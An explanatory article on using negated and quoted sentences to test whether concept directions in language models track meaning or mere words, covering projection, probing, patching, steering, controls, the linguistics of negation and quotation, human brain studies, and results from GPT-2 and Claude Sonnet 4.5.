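# Negated and quoted sentences as tests of concept representations in language models

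## What the test is and how it is run

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. It turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, then uses them to make each prediction. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They often find a *concept direction*, a single direction in the space of activations along which, for example, praise lies towards one end and complaint towards the other. Researchers have found such directions for truthfulness, sentiment and other abstract concepts and use them to monitor models, according to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026).

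Negated and quoted sentences can be used to check whether such a direction represents the concept in its label. A direction labelled "positive sentiment" that gives "The film was good" a high score may be responding to the opinion expressed or to the word "good" regardless of context. Ordinary examples cannot separate the two, because people mostly use words like "good" for films they like and words like "bad" for films they dislike. Collecting more reviews with the same pattern does not help.

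Two small changes to a sentence can separate the word "good" from the author's praise. "The film was not good" keeps the word and reverses the opinion. "My brother said 'the film was good'" keeps the whole clause but removes the author's *commitment* to it, meaning the author no longer presents the praise as their own view. If the score stays high on both sentences, the simpler explanation is that it tracks the word.

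The ambiguity often enters when researchers build the direction. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an automated interpretability agent to write 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the word carrying the concept. The pairs are meant to isolate the concept, but they isolate the word just as well.

Older word-embedding models such as Word2Vec could not pass the test. They gave each word one fixed vector, as Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, so "good" had the same vector after "not" as anywhere else. Current models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word based on its context, so the vector at "good" can change after "not". Researchers have to measure whether it changes along the direction they have labelled "sentiment".

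### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Virtually all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of *layers* then updates these vectors. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a second module, the MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at that position, the *residual stream*. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write its final state in a model with $L$ layers as a plain sum:

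$$h_{L+1} = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L}(A_i + M_i)$$

Here $E$ is the token's starting vector, and $A_i$ and $M_i$ are what the attention module and the MLP of layer $i$ add.

In models that generate text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When such a model processes "good" in "The film was not good", it can use the word "not". In "The film was good, or so he claimed", the retraction comes after "good", so it can affect the model's representations only at later positions.

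### Directions, projections and interventions

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract two averages. Let $P$ be a set of positive examples, $N$ a set of negative ones, and $h_\ell(x)$ the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for example $x$. The difference-of-means direction is

$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h_\ell(x)$$

A new sentence then gets a score, its *projection*, which is the dot product of its activation with the direction scaled to length one. Most uses of the test also subtract a neutral point $c$:

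$$s(x) = \big(h_\ell(x) - c\big)\cdot \frac{d_\ell}{\lVert d_\ell\rVert}$$

The sign shows which side of the concept the sentence falls on, and the size shows how far.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a label from activations. Its weights also form a direction, which can be very close to the difference-of-means direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two directions in the first layer of the small model GPT-2 (1 would mean the same direction). Other methods in the same comparison agreed less, with a similarity of 0.73 for the lowest pair.

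Projections and probes show that an activation carries some information, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. In *activation patching*, they overwrite some activations in one run with stored activations from a run on a different input, and observe the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). For instance, they could run a model on the negated review, replace the activation at "good" with the one from the plain review, and see whether the continuation becomes favourable. Tigges and colleagues also use a narrower version that replaces only the component along one direction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that variations in method and in the measure of success can lead to different interpretations.

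*Steering* adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $d$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, giving $h' = h + \alpha d$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the activations towards the concept and a negative one pushes them away. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) steer translations with a direction for negation, and call it a "flip" when the output changes from affirmative to negated or back. This differs from a projection crossing its neutral point. The random directions they tested for comparison typically reversed no translations.

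A random direction is a weak control if activations hardly vary along it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore compared the probe's direction with 200 random directions along which activations varied about as much. Removing the probe's direction damaged performance more than removing any of the 200. Even so, removing it did not erase the information from the activations, so a direction can matter to a model's behaviour without being the only place where the concept is stored.

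### Flip, attenuation and persistence

The test uses *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Here that feature is usually *polarity*, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Adding "not" can have one of three effects on the projection. In a *flip*, the projection moves to the opposite side of the neutral point. In *attenuation*, it moves towards the neutral point but does not cross it. In *persistence*, it stays about where it was. The same terms describe the effects of quotation.

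Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands. The average activation is (5, 2) for positive adjectives and (1, 2) for negative ones. The difference is (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one, so an activation's projection is its first number. The neutral point is 3, halfway between the projected averages of 5 and 1.

| Sentence | Activation at "good" | Projection minus 3 | Outcome |
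|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | (5.5, 1) | +2.5 | starting value |
| The film was not good, model A | (1.0, 4) | −2.0 | flip |
| The film was not good, model B | (3.5, 4) | +0.5 | attenuation |
| The film was not good, model C | (5.3, 4) | +2.3 | persistence |
| My brother said "the film was good", model C | (5.4, 3) | +2.4 | persistence |

For model C, the direction looks like a detector of the word "good". But the second number rose from 1 to 4 when "not" was added, so the model represents the negation somewhere that this direction does not measure, and a later layer may still combine it with "good". Persistence is therefore much weaker evidence about what the whole model can do than about the direction itself.

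Attenuation needs its own category, because a yes-or-no count hides it. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in model outputs. Given prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", six models preferred the correct answer on only 45 to 58% of the negated prompts. Yet in 95 to 98% of pairs, the preference moved in the right direction compared with the affirmative prompt. The same models therefore look close to guessing or nearly perfect, depending on whether the test counts only complete reversals or any movement in the right direction.

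### Position, layer and neutral point

Every token has its own residual stream, so researchers must decide where to take the reading. A reading at the concept word itself, "good", favours persistence because the word's own meaning is strongest there. The final full stop has no sentiment of its own, but Tigges and colleagues found that models collect sentiment at commas and full stops. A high projection at the full stop of a negated sentence therefore means that the model has carried sentiment over from other tokens. Nguyen and colleagues took readings at both the negated verb and the last token of the sentence.

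For a chat model, a third candidate is the token just before the reply begins, where *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its concept vectors. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured emotion directions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the punctuation ending the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the coming reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the punctuation. If a user writes "I am not sad.", the full stop is therefore a better place than the colon to look for what the user has expressed, because the colon mostly reflects the tone of the reply.

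Inserting "not" into a prompt shifts every later word by one position. To compare the two prompts in a pair, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, match their words, skipping the negation, and then subtract one activation from the other at each matched position and layer.

The choice of layer can affect the result as much as the choice of position. Early layers mostly represent the individual word and later layers add context, so the same sentence in the same model can show persistence early and attenuation late. Sofroniew and colleagues take most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through the model. Nguyen and colleagues searched between 10 and 55% of the model's depth for the place where steering worked best. Researchers must also choose whether to use the same direction for every layer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) computes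 a new one for each layer, whereas Zhou and colleagues, looking for a direction for "not", took the one from the best layer and projected the activations of all layers onto it. With a single direction, a drop in a late layer may mean that the concept has weakened, or that the model now represents it in a somewhat different direction.

Whether a projection counts as a flip also depends on the neutral point. *Beyond Fixed Directions* uses the average of the training activations, and Tigges and colleagues likewise centre their flips on the mean activation. The invented example used the midpoint between the two groups, which equals the training average only if the groups are the same size. With three positive examples for every negative one, the average would be 4, so model B's 3.5 would fall below neutral and count as a flip instead of attenuation. If no neutral point were subtracted, model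 A's 1.0 would be above zero and count as attenuation instead of a flip. Both labels would change even though the models had not. For a one-sided concept such as sadness, it is doubtful whether a flip means anything, since a person who is not sad need not be happy. It is safer to publish the projections along with the count of flips.

### Controls

A projection may drop after "not" for reasons unrelated to negation, since any extra word lengthens the sentence and leaves traces in the activations of its neighbours. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) trained classifiers to detect whether a sentence contained "not" from the activation of another token. The classifiers reached accuracies of 72 to 77%, with 50% as chance. The trace was stronger in tokens inside the *scope* of the negation, the part of the sentence it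 applies to, than in tokens at the same distance outside it. However, they found that other words also leave a stronger trace within their own clause, so this difference may not reflect a grasp of the scope of negation.

The negated sentence needs a partner with a non-negating word in the same position. Zhou and colleagues pair "An animal that is not an amphibian" with "An animal that is indeed an amphibian". "The film was not good" could be paired with "The film was also good". "Indeed" is emphatic and might raise a sentiment score by itself, which is a reason to try several words. If "not" lowers the projection by 2 and "also" lowers it by 1.5, negation accounts for only 0.5 of the drop.

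Another mistake is to credit a direction with handling negation when its projection drops wherever a "not" appears, regardless of what the "not" applies to. "The film that did not win was good" can reveal this, because the "not" belongs to another clause and the film is still praised. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) provides 1,202 sets of six examples with no, one or two negations, some of which affect the inference in question and some of which do not. A system that ignores negation gets four of the six conditions right, for a score of 66%. With its best prompt, InstructGPT scored 82% overall, but it got fewer than half of the examples right where one negation affected the inference and another did not. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), RoBERTa-large reaches 100% in all six conditions after training on the set. The sentences are still useful for reading projections,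 since a perfect score can come from more than one internal procedure.

Double negation tests the opposite movement. In "It is not the case that the film was not good", the projection should return to the positive side. A direction whose projection drops further with each "not" fails this test, even if it flipped cleanly on the simple pair. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) gives the linguistic reason: someone who denies that the farmer didn't own a cow is committed to there being a cow, and can go on to talk about it. The projection only has to return to the correct side of neutral, without matching the plain sentence exactly. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) points out that "not not x" does not always mean x, and "not a bad film" is fainter praise than "a good film".

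Quotation needs a control of its own, because quotation marks come with their own associations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists several internal features of a model that automatic labelling describes as active on quoted speech and dialogue. If such a feature overlaps with the sentiment direction, quoting anything at all will move the score. The remedy is to quote something neutral, such as "My brother said 'the film was in French'", and to subtract its shift:

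$$\big[s(\text{quoted praise}) - s(\text{plain praise})\big] - \big[s(\text{quoted neutral}) - s(\text{plain neutral})\big]$$

Suppose quoting a sentence of praise lowers its score from 2.5 to 1.0, and quoting a neutral sentence lowers its score from 0.1 to −1.1. Then 1.2 points of the 1.5-point drop for praise come from the act of quoting, and only 0.3 relates to whose opinion it is.

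## Theory: what a correct representation should do under negation and quotation

Whether a projection ought to flip after "not" depends on what the negated sentence means. Most theories of meaning start from *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of an expression is determined by its parts and how they are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) illustrates it with an artificial language by the logician Gottlob Frege. In that language, the name "Caesar" refers to a person, and "conquered" refers to a function that takes two objects and returns a truth value. The function returns true for Caesar and Gaul, and false for Cicero and Gaul. Negation can be treated as another function, which swaps true and false, so applying it twice restores the original value.

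On this view, "good" means the same in "not good" as it does anywhere else, and only the phrase has a different meaning. The representation of "good" can therefore persist at that word without error, but the representation of the whole sentence should not keep the value of its positive part. A transformer has no separate slot for the phrase, however, so the vector at "good" may carry the word's meaning, the phrase's meaning or both. This is another reason to also take a reading at the end of the sentence.

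Compositionality puts few limits on how a model arrives at the right meaning. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, explain that theorists can recast any assignment of meanings to sentences as compositional. They separate *outcome compositionality*, where the inputs and outputs look compositional, from *process compositionality*, where the system carries out the steps. Someone who has memorised "better late than never" as a single unit may show only outcome compositionality. Correct answers to questions about negated sentences are also evidence about outcomes, so researchers use projections to look for evidence about the process.

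### Opposites with a middle ground

"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are *contradictories*, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "Good" and "bad" are *contraries*, because a film cannot be both, though it can be neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) adds that some contraries, such as "odd" and "even", have nothing in between.

"Not happy" does not mean "sad" because a mood can be neither. Suppose people rate their mood from 1 to 7, where 1 and 2 count as sad, 3 to 5 as neither, and 6 and 7 as happy. "Not happy" covers everything from 1 to 5. If those five moods are equally common, their average is 3, one point below the midpoint of 4, whereas "sad" averages 1.5. A good mood direction should therefore place "not happy" only slightly on the sad side. If 5 is by far the most common, the average can even stay above 4, and attenuation is then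 the correct result.

Listeners also infer more from negation than its literal meaning. Gotzner and Mazzarella (2021), in *Face Management and Negative Strengthening*, describe how "John is not kind" tends to suggest that John is rather mean, while "John is not mean" usually places him somewhere in the middle. The traditional explanation is that a speaker may say "not kind" out of politeness, to avoid the blunter word "mean", but has no such reason to avoid calling someone kind. The speaker can easily cancel the suggestion that John is mean by adding "but he is not mean either". Albu, Tsaregorodtseva and colleagues (2026), in *How Tall Is a Boy Who Isn't Short?*, describe the same pattern for height, where people typically take "not tall" to mean rather short and "not short" to mean neither short nor tall. Gotzner and Mazzarella cite two studies that found no such asymmetry, although in those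 studies, too, "sad" conveyed less happiness than "not happy".

In *litotes*, a form of understatement, a speaker asserts something indirectly by denying its contrary, as when a delighted critic calls a film "not bad". A lukewarm critic might use the same words, so a sentiment direction can be right to score them differently in different contexts. The correct score also depends on the strength of the adjective. *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics* (2018) points out that "John is not stunning" literally means only that John is less than stunning. Similarly, a film that is "not superb" may still be good, so a score that remains mildly positive can be accurate.

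Some adjectives behave differently from "good" under negation. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner (2022), in *Negation, polarity and scale structure*, found that negating *absolute* adjectives such as "clean", whose standard lies at an end of the scale, can produce either the opposite ("dirty") or a middling reading ("neither clean nor dirty"). Other words have no single opposite. *The Post-verbal Effect of Negators in Mongolian Contradictory Negations* (2021) notes that "The window is not open" leaves one alternative, but "The skirt is not red" leaves many. Negating "red" should therefore lower the value along a redness direction, but there is no opposite colour for it to switch to.

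Some sentences have no agreed truth value. Frege held that "Kepler died in misery" and its negation both presuppose that Kepler existed. On his view, a sentence whose subject does not exist, such as "The king of France is not bald", is neither true nor false. Bertrand Russell thought this sentence was ambiguous, true on one reading and false on the other. The scope of a negation can also cause trouble. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or that not everybody did, and "not certain that it will rain" differs from "certain that it will not rain". Test sentences for a truth direction should avoid such cases unless the test is about them.

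### Quotation and commitment

Quotation raises a different problem because it leaves the words and their order intact. Philosophers distinguish the *use* of an expression from its *mention*. "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions it to talk about a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) shows that synonyms are not interchangeable in a mention. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but "'Unmarried man' has eight letters" is false. Mentions don't always have quotation marks, since writers sometimes use italics instead and speakers often use nothing. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) classes quotation as a kind of *metalanguage*, or language about language.

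Most quotations in ordinary text do more than mention a word. Direct quotation gives a speaker's words, as in *My brother said, "The film was good."* Indirect quotation gives only the content, as in *My brother said that the film was good.* In mixed quotation, the quoted words help to state the speaker's opinion and also show how he put it, as in *My brother said that the film was "good in parts".* Scare quotes show the writer's distance from a word without attributing it to anyone in particular, as in *The "good" film lasted four hours.* Mario Gómez-Torrente observes that scare quotes do not appear to affect whether the sentence is true. They can therefore reverse the apparent praise without changing the facts the sentence states.

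In all the reports of the brother's opinion, a reader has to know that the brother liked the film to say whether he would recommend it. A good representation must therefore keep the quoted content readable, even though the author is no longer committed to it. The score on a direction that represents the opinion described in the clause should persist. If the direction represents the author's own opinion, the score should move to neutral. A flip would be an error, as would persistence, because someone who repeats praise has not criticised anything. The label "positive sentiment" fits either direction, so researchers need to decide whose sentiment they mean before they judge the result.

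The same choice arises for truth. In "My brother said that Paris is in Spain", the clause about Paris is false, but the whole sentence is true if he said it. The author claims only that he said it. A direction that represents whether the clause is true should show persistence, while one that represents the author's commitment to the clause should move to neutral.

The table gives the results to expect from a direction for the author's sentiment and from one for truth.

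| Change | Sentiment example | Author's sentiment | Truth example | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a positive or true clause | The film was not good | Weak flip or attenuation | Paris is not in France | Flip to false |
| "Not" with a negative or false clause | The film was not bad | Attenuation or weak flip | Paris is not in Spain | Flip to true |
| "Not" with a very strong word | The film was not superb | Often attenuation | No counterpart | No counterpart |
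| Double negation | It is not the case that the film was not good | Return to positive, perhaps weaker | It is not the case that Paris is not in France | Return to true |
| Direct or indirect report | My brother said the film was good | Neutral | My brother said Paris is in France | Persistence for the clause; the whole depends on what he said |
| Scare quotes | The "good" film lasted four hours | Neutral or negative | The "charming" city of Paris is in France | Persistence |
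| Mention | "Good" has four letters | Neutral | "Paris" has five letters | True because of the spelling |

### Why "not" cannot be a fixed shift

The first two rows of the table call for movements in opposite directions. This rules out the simplest way in which a model could represent negation, which is to add the same vector every time the word "not" appears. Let $x$ be the activation for an adjective, measured from the neutral point, $w$ the sentiment direction scaled to length one, and $n$ the fixed vector. The new projection is

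$$w\cdot(x+n) = w\cdot x + w\cdot n$$

The last term is the same number for every adjective. Suppose "good" starts at +2 and "bad" at −2. Turning +2 into −2 requires $w\cdot n = -4$, but turning −2 into +2 requires $w\cdot n = +4$. With the value that works for "good", "not bad" would score −6, three times as negative as "bad". The same problem arises if negation only weakens the adjective (attenuation), because bringing both words closer to zero requires a negative shift for "good" and a positive one for "bad".

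This limit helps explain why early word vectors represented negation poorly. Millière describes how Word2Vec captured some relations as fixed offsets, so that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". The offset from "walk" to "walked" also resembled the one from "swim" to "swam". No single offset can take "good" to "not good" and "bad" to "not bad" along a sentiment direction. Averaging a phrase's word vectors fails for the same reason, because "not" contributes the same amount whatever it accompanies.

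Multiplication does work. If $s$ is the original projection, negation could produce $s' = ks$. A value of $k=-1$ gives a complete reversal, a value between −1 and 0 a weak flip, a value between 0 and 1 attenuation, and $k=1$ persistence. In the full space of activations, the corresponding change is

$$x' = x - (1-k)(w\cdot x)\,w$$

The amount added now depends on $w\cdot x$, the sentiment already present. A rule for negation can still combine this multiplication with a fixed shift. Suppose "not good" should have a sentiment of −1 and "not bad" +0.2, in line with the asymmetry that Gotzner and Mazzarella describe. The rule $s' = -0.3s - 0.4$ gives these values. Its first term moves the two adjectives in opposite directions, and its second makes the result for "not good" more extreme than the one for "not bad".

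A test that uses only positive adjectives cannot distinguish negation from a fixed drop in score whenever "not" appears. Either would make "not good", "not kind" and "not fun" score lower than their plain versions. The test must also include negative adjectives and check that "not" raises their scores.

### Truth as an exclusive-or

The same problem appears in a discrete form for factual sentences. Suppose a model represents whether a sentence's subject and predicate match ($m=1$ for "Paris" and "in France", $m=0$ for "Paris" and "in Spain") and whether the sentence is negated ($g=1$) or not ($g=0$).

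| Sentence | Match $m$ | Negated $g$ | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 0 | No |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | No |
| Paris is not in Spain | 0 | 1 | Yes |

A sentence is true when exactly one of the two features is present, a function called *exclusive-or*. A linear readout calculates $am + bg + c$ and classifies the sentence as true if the result is above zero. The two true sentences require $a + c > 0$ and $b + c > 0$, which add up to $a + b + 2c > 0$. The two false sentences require $c \le 0$ and $a + b + c \le 0$, which add up to $a + b + 2c \le 0$. These sums contradict each other, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ classifies all four sentences correctly.

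A linear readout can compute truth once it also has the product of match and polarity, because truth equals $m + g - 2mg$. If a linear probe classifies new affirmative and negated sentences correctly, an earlier step in the model must have combined match and polarity nonlinearly. Affirmative sentences alone cannot show this, because match and truth always coincide in them and a probe trained only on them may learn either one.

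### Parts of a transformer that can combine the two

An MLP can supply the missing product. Its neurons apply a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case sets negative inputs to zero. A neuron that computes $\max(0, m+g-1)$ is active only when a sentence matches and is negated. Subtracting twice its output from $m+g$ gives the correct truth value for all four combinations of $m$ and $g$. For sentiment, one neuron could respond to "positive and negated" and push the projection down, while another responds to "negative and negated" and pushes it up. Many current models use gated MLPs, which directly multiply two functions of their input.

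Attention units, or *heads*, can also make the effect of "not" depend on the adjective, but a single head can do so only in a limited way. In a model that works from left to right, the vector at "not" is the same before "good" and "bad", because "not" cannot attend to later words. A head at the adjective copies a transformed version of that vector, and the adjective affects only how much it copies. The copied vector can therefore shift the representations of "good" and "bad" by different amounts, but not in opposite directions. Two heads could produce opposite shifts if one responded mainly to positive adjectives and the other mainly to negative ones. Attention weights also sum to one, so a head that attends more to "not" attends less to other words and may weaken their contribution.

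A third component, *normalisation*, rescales the vector to a standard length before each module reads it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a sentiment projection of +2, and "not" adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the activation and the sentiment direction. The sum has length 14.1, and scaling it back to 10 reduces the projection to 1.4. A projection of −2 would shrink to −1.4. Normalisation can therefore attenuate the sentiment of both adjectives without any mechanism specific to negation, and any other word that adds a long vector would have the same effect. This is why the controls with "also" and "indeed" are needed even when "not good" and "not bad" both move towards neutral. Causal experiments can test whether real models build up the negated meaning or suppress the affirmed one.

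Transformers can learn the required computation from text alone, at least in an artificial language. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained models from scratch on logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Each training text joined two formulas of equal truth value with an equals sign. A model similar to the small GPT-2 then evaluated new formulas with 97.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A probe of its activations predicted with 98.8% accuracy whether two formulas had the same truth value. When the researchers changed the language so that a symbol's value could depend on its context, the probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%. Meaning in English can also depend on context, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to English.

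### How people process "not"

People understand negation well, so their behaviour and brain activity can show what steps to expect before a correct interpretation. According to an old *two-step* account, they first represent what the sentence denies. *"Looking at" Negation* (2021) traces the idea to Russell, who reported that when he said "this is not blue", he somehow first considered the thing to be blue and then rejected that. In the modern version, someone who reads "the door is not open" first imagines an open door and then a closed one. According to the rival *fusion* account, described in *Can We Prepare to Negate?* (2020), readers imagine the closed door immediately, and need the extra step only for sentences such as "The dress was not red" when they do not know the actual colour.

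An early experiment by Fischler and colleagues supported a two-step account of negation, in which readers first process the affirmative and then negate it. Participants read sentences such as "A robin is not a tree" and "A robin is not a bird" while electrodes recorded the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word fits its context poorly. *Dogs Cannot Bark* reports that the response was larger for "tree" than for "bird", although the sentence with "tree" is the true one. The N400 varied with the match between subject and predicate, regardless of the negation. However, *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation* (2019) cites a later study in which false negated sentences ("Zebras are not stripy") and false affirmative ones ("Ladybirds are stripy") had the same effect on the N400, so processing the affirmative first does not seem to be compulsory.

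*Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest human parallel to reading projections. In its first experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really really good" or "really not bad" one word at a time and moved a mouse to rate the meaning on a scale between two opposites. For affirmative phrases, they moved towards the adjective's side from 300 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. For negated phrases, they first moved towards that same side, between 450 and 580 milliseconds, and turned towards the opposite side only from 700 milliseconds. The final ratings for "not good" lay on the "bad" side but closer to the middle than those for "bad", which this report calls a weak flip. The effect of "not" also depended strongly on which of the two opposites it modified, as it should if negation is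 not a fixed shift. A replication with 55 people, who received no feedback on their ratings, found the same sequence with a later turn, at 910 milliseconds.

In the second experiment, researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 26 people as they read similar phrases. The researchers trained classifiers to tell low adjectives such as "bad" and "quiet" from high ones such as "good" and "loud" in affirmative phrases, then applied them to negated phrases. The classifiers should have scored below chance if "not" inverted the representation, and at chance if it replaced the representation with an unrelated one. Instead they scored above chance in four periods between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared.

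To test whether negation weakens the representation or leaves it unchanged, Zuanazzi and colleagues also trained classifiers on negated and non-negated phrases together and compared their accuracy on each. Accuracy was lower for negated phrases, but only between 130 and 190 milliseconds (p = 0.040). The evidence against an early inversion is therefore stronger than the evidence that "not" weakens the representation. Beta rhythms over areas that control movement were also stronger for negated phrases. Other research links these rhythms to inhibiting responses, and Zuanazzi and colleagues suggest that negation may use the same general mechanism.

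The ratings eventually crossed the midpoint, but the brain recordings showed no reversal at any stage. Zuanazzi and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the tasks, since participants in the scanner only answered a yes-or-no question after each phrase instead of rating it continuously. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) caution in *"Not" in the brain and behavior* that the response to "good" may look similar across phrases partly because the word looks the same on the screen. Zuanazzi and colleagues reply that their adjectives varied in appearance and that the similarity lasted longer than purely visual processing should. They tested only contraries, so the results may not apply to pairs such as "dead" and "alive", which have no middle ground.

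## Readings of sentiment and emotion, layer by layer

Tigges and colleagues introduced the layer-by-layer negation test, running it on GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers. To find a sentiment direction, they generated short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". Each review contained either two positive words or two negative ones. They found the direction from the activations at the adjectives and held out the verbs to test whether it also worked on them.

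They compared five methods, including the difference of means and logistic regression. *K-means* clustering sorts the activations into two groups without using the labels, then takes the direction from one group's centre to the other's. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) also ignores the labels and takes the direction along which the activations vary most. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) adjusts a direction so that swapping activations along it between a positive and a negative review changes the model's prediction as much as possible.

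The directions had some influence on models' predictions. In the larger model Pythia-1.4b, swapping only the component along one of them reversed the prediction for 73 to 100% of the template reviews. On real film reviews, the direction found by DAS reversed 54% of predictions, and those found by the other methods reversed 12 to 17%. A random direction reversed less than 1% on either set of reviews.

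### The flips in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues tested negation with 27 examples, using text such as "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." They measured the projection at the negated word, for instance "doubt", after layer 1 and again after layer 10. For a similar text, they showed the projections at all 12 layers, and those for "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" all moved from the negative to the positive side within a few layers.

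| Method | Examples that flipped | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| K-means | 96% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% |

The size is a word's final distance from the mean activation, as a percentage of its starting distance. At 100%, a word that starts 2 points below the mean ends 2 points above it, and at 45% it ends 0.9 points above. Under the earlier rule $s' = ks$, the medians correspond to $k$ from about −0.44 to −1.07, or from a weak flip to a complete reversal.

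The size of the change depends heavily on the method. The median flip was 86% with logistic regression and 45% with the difference of means, although the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the first layer. That similarity still leaves an angle of about 8 degrees between them. By layer 10, the intervening layers have added a lot to the activation, and a slight tilt towards any of it can change the projection. The sign of the change is therefore better established than its size.

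With 27 examples, 78% is 21 flips. Even if the researchers had drawn their sentences at random, the 95% interval would be about 59 to 89% for PCA and 88 to 100% for logistic regression. Flips are clearly common in sentences like these, but the sample is too small to rank the methods precisely or to show what happens when "not" is far from the word it negates.

The table also compares two layers of the same negated sentence, whereas a minimal pair would compare "Don't doubt it" with "I doubt it" at the same layer. If "doubt" drifted towards the positive side between layers 1 and 10 even without negation, the drift would look like an effect of negation. The sample text partly guards against this because it negates both a negative word ("doubt") and a positive one ("like"), and a uniform drift could not reverse both. However, the pooled rates do not show the results for each kind of word separately,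 and the table has no random direction for comparison.

Better evidence that negation is responsible comes from individual neurons in the MLPs. Tigges and colleagues looked for neurons whose output lies unusually close to the sentiment direction. One in layer 3 is active on "hesitate" after a negation, and one in layer 5 is active on negative words after contractions such as "didn't". These resemble the neuron for "negative and negated" that the theory requires. The researchers traced the "hesitate" neuron back through the model by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate", where "always" serves as the missing control word. An attention head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". The researchers describe these examples as anecdotal and did not work out the full mechanism.

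### Sentiment at commas and names

The flips concern the negated word, but a model stores much of the sentiment it later uses at other tokens, such as commas. Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8b on stories about two people. In one story, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and the model has to predict how John feels about an invitation. When they replaced the activations from "John hates parties," including the comma, with those from "John loves parties," the model's preference for the original answer fell by 75%. It fell by 38% when they replaced only the activations at the words, and by 37% when they replaced only those at the comma.

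The punctuation matters more when more irrelevant text follows the phrases. When the phrases ended in full stops and no irrelevant text followed, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text, the ratio was 1.15. Some attention heads also carried the information from the comma to a later mention of the person's name and to the word "feels", and other heads read it there.

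Real film reviews gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues chose reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the direction only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full drop.

In a sentence such as "The film was not good, and we left early", the comma is a natural second place to take a reading because it comes after both "not" and "good", and later layers may rely on it more than on "good". If the projection turns negative at "good" but stays positive at the comma, the change at "good" may have little effect on the output.

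### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues ran a negation test on a much more capable model, using a different kind of direction. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. Hong (2026) notes in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* that the stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. The word "happy" was therefore not used to make the "happy" vector, which removes the most direct way the vector could become a detector of the word.

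The researchers fed the stories back to the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\mu_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, its vector is

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\mu_k$$

They then cleaned the vectors using dialogues without emotional content. They found the directions along which activations vary most in these dialogues, taking enough directions to account for half the variation, and removed the components along those directions from every vector.

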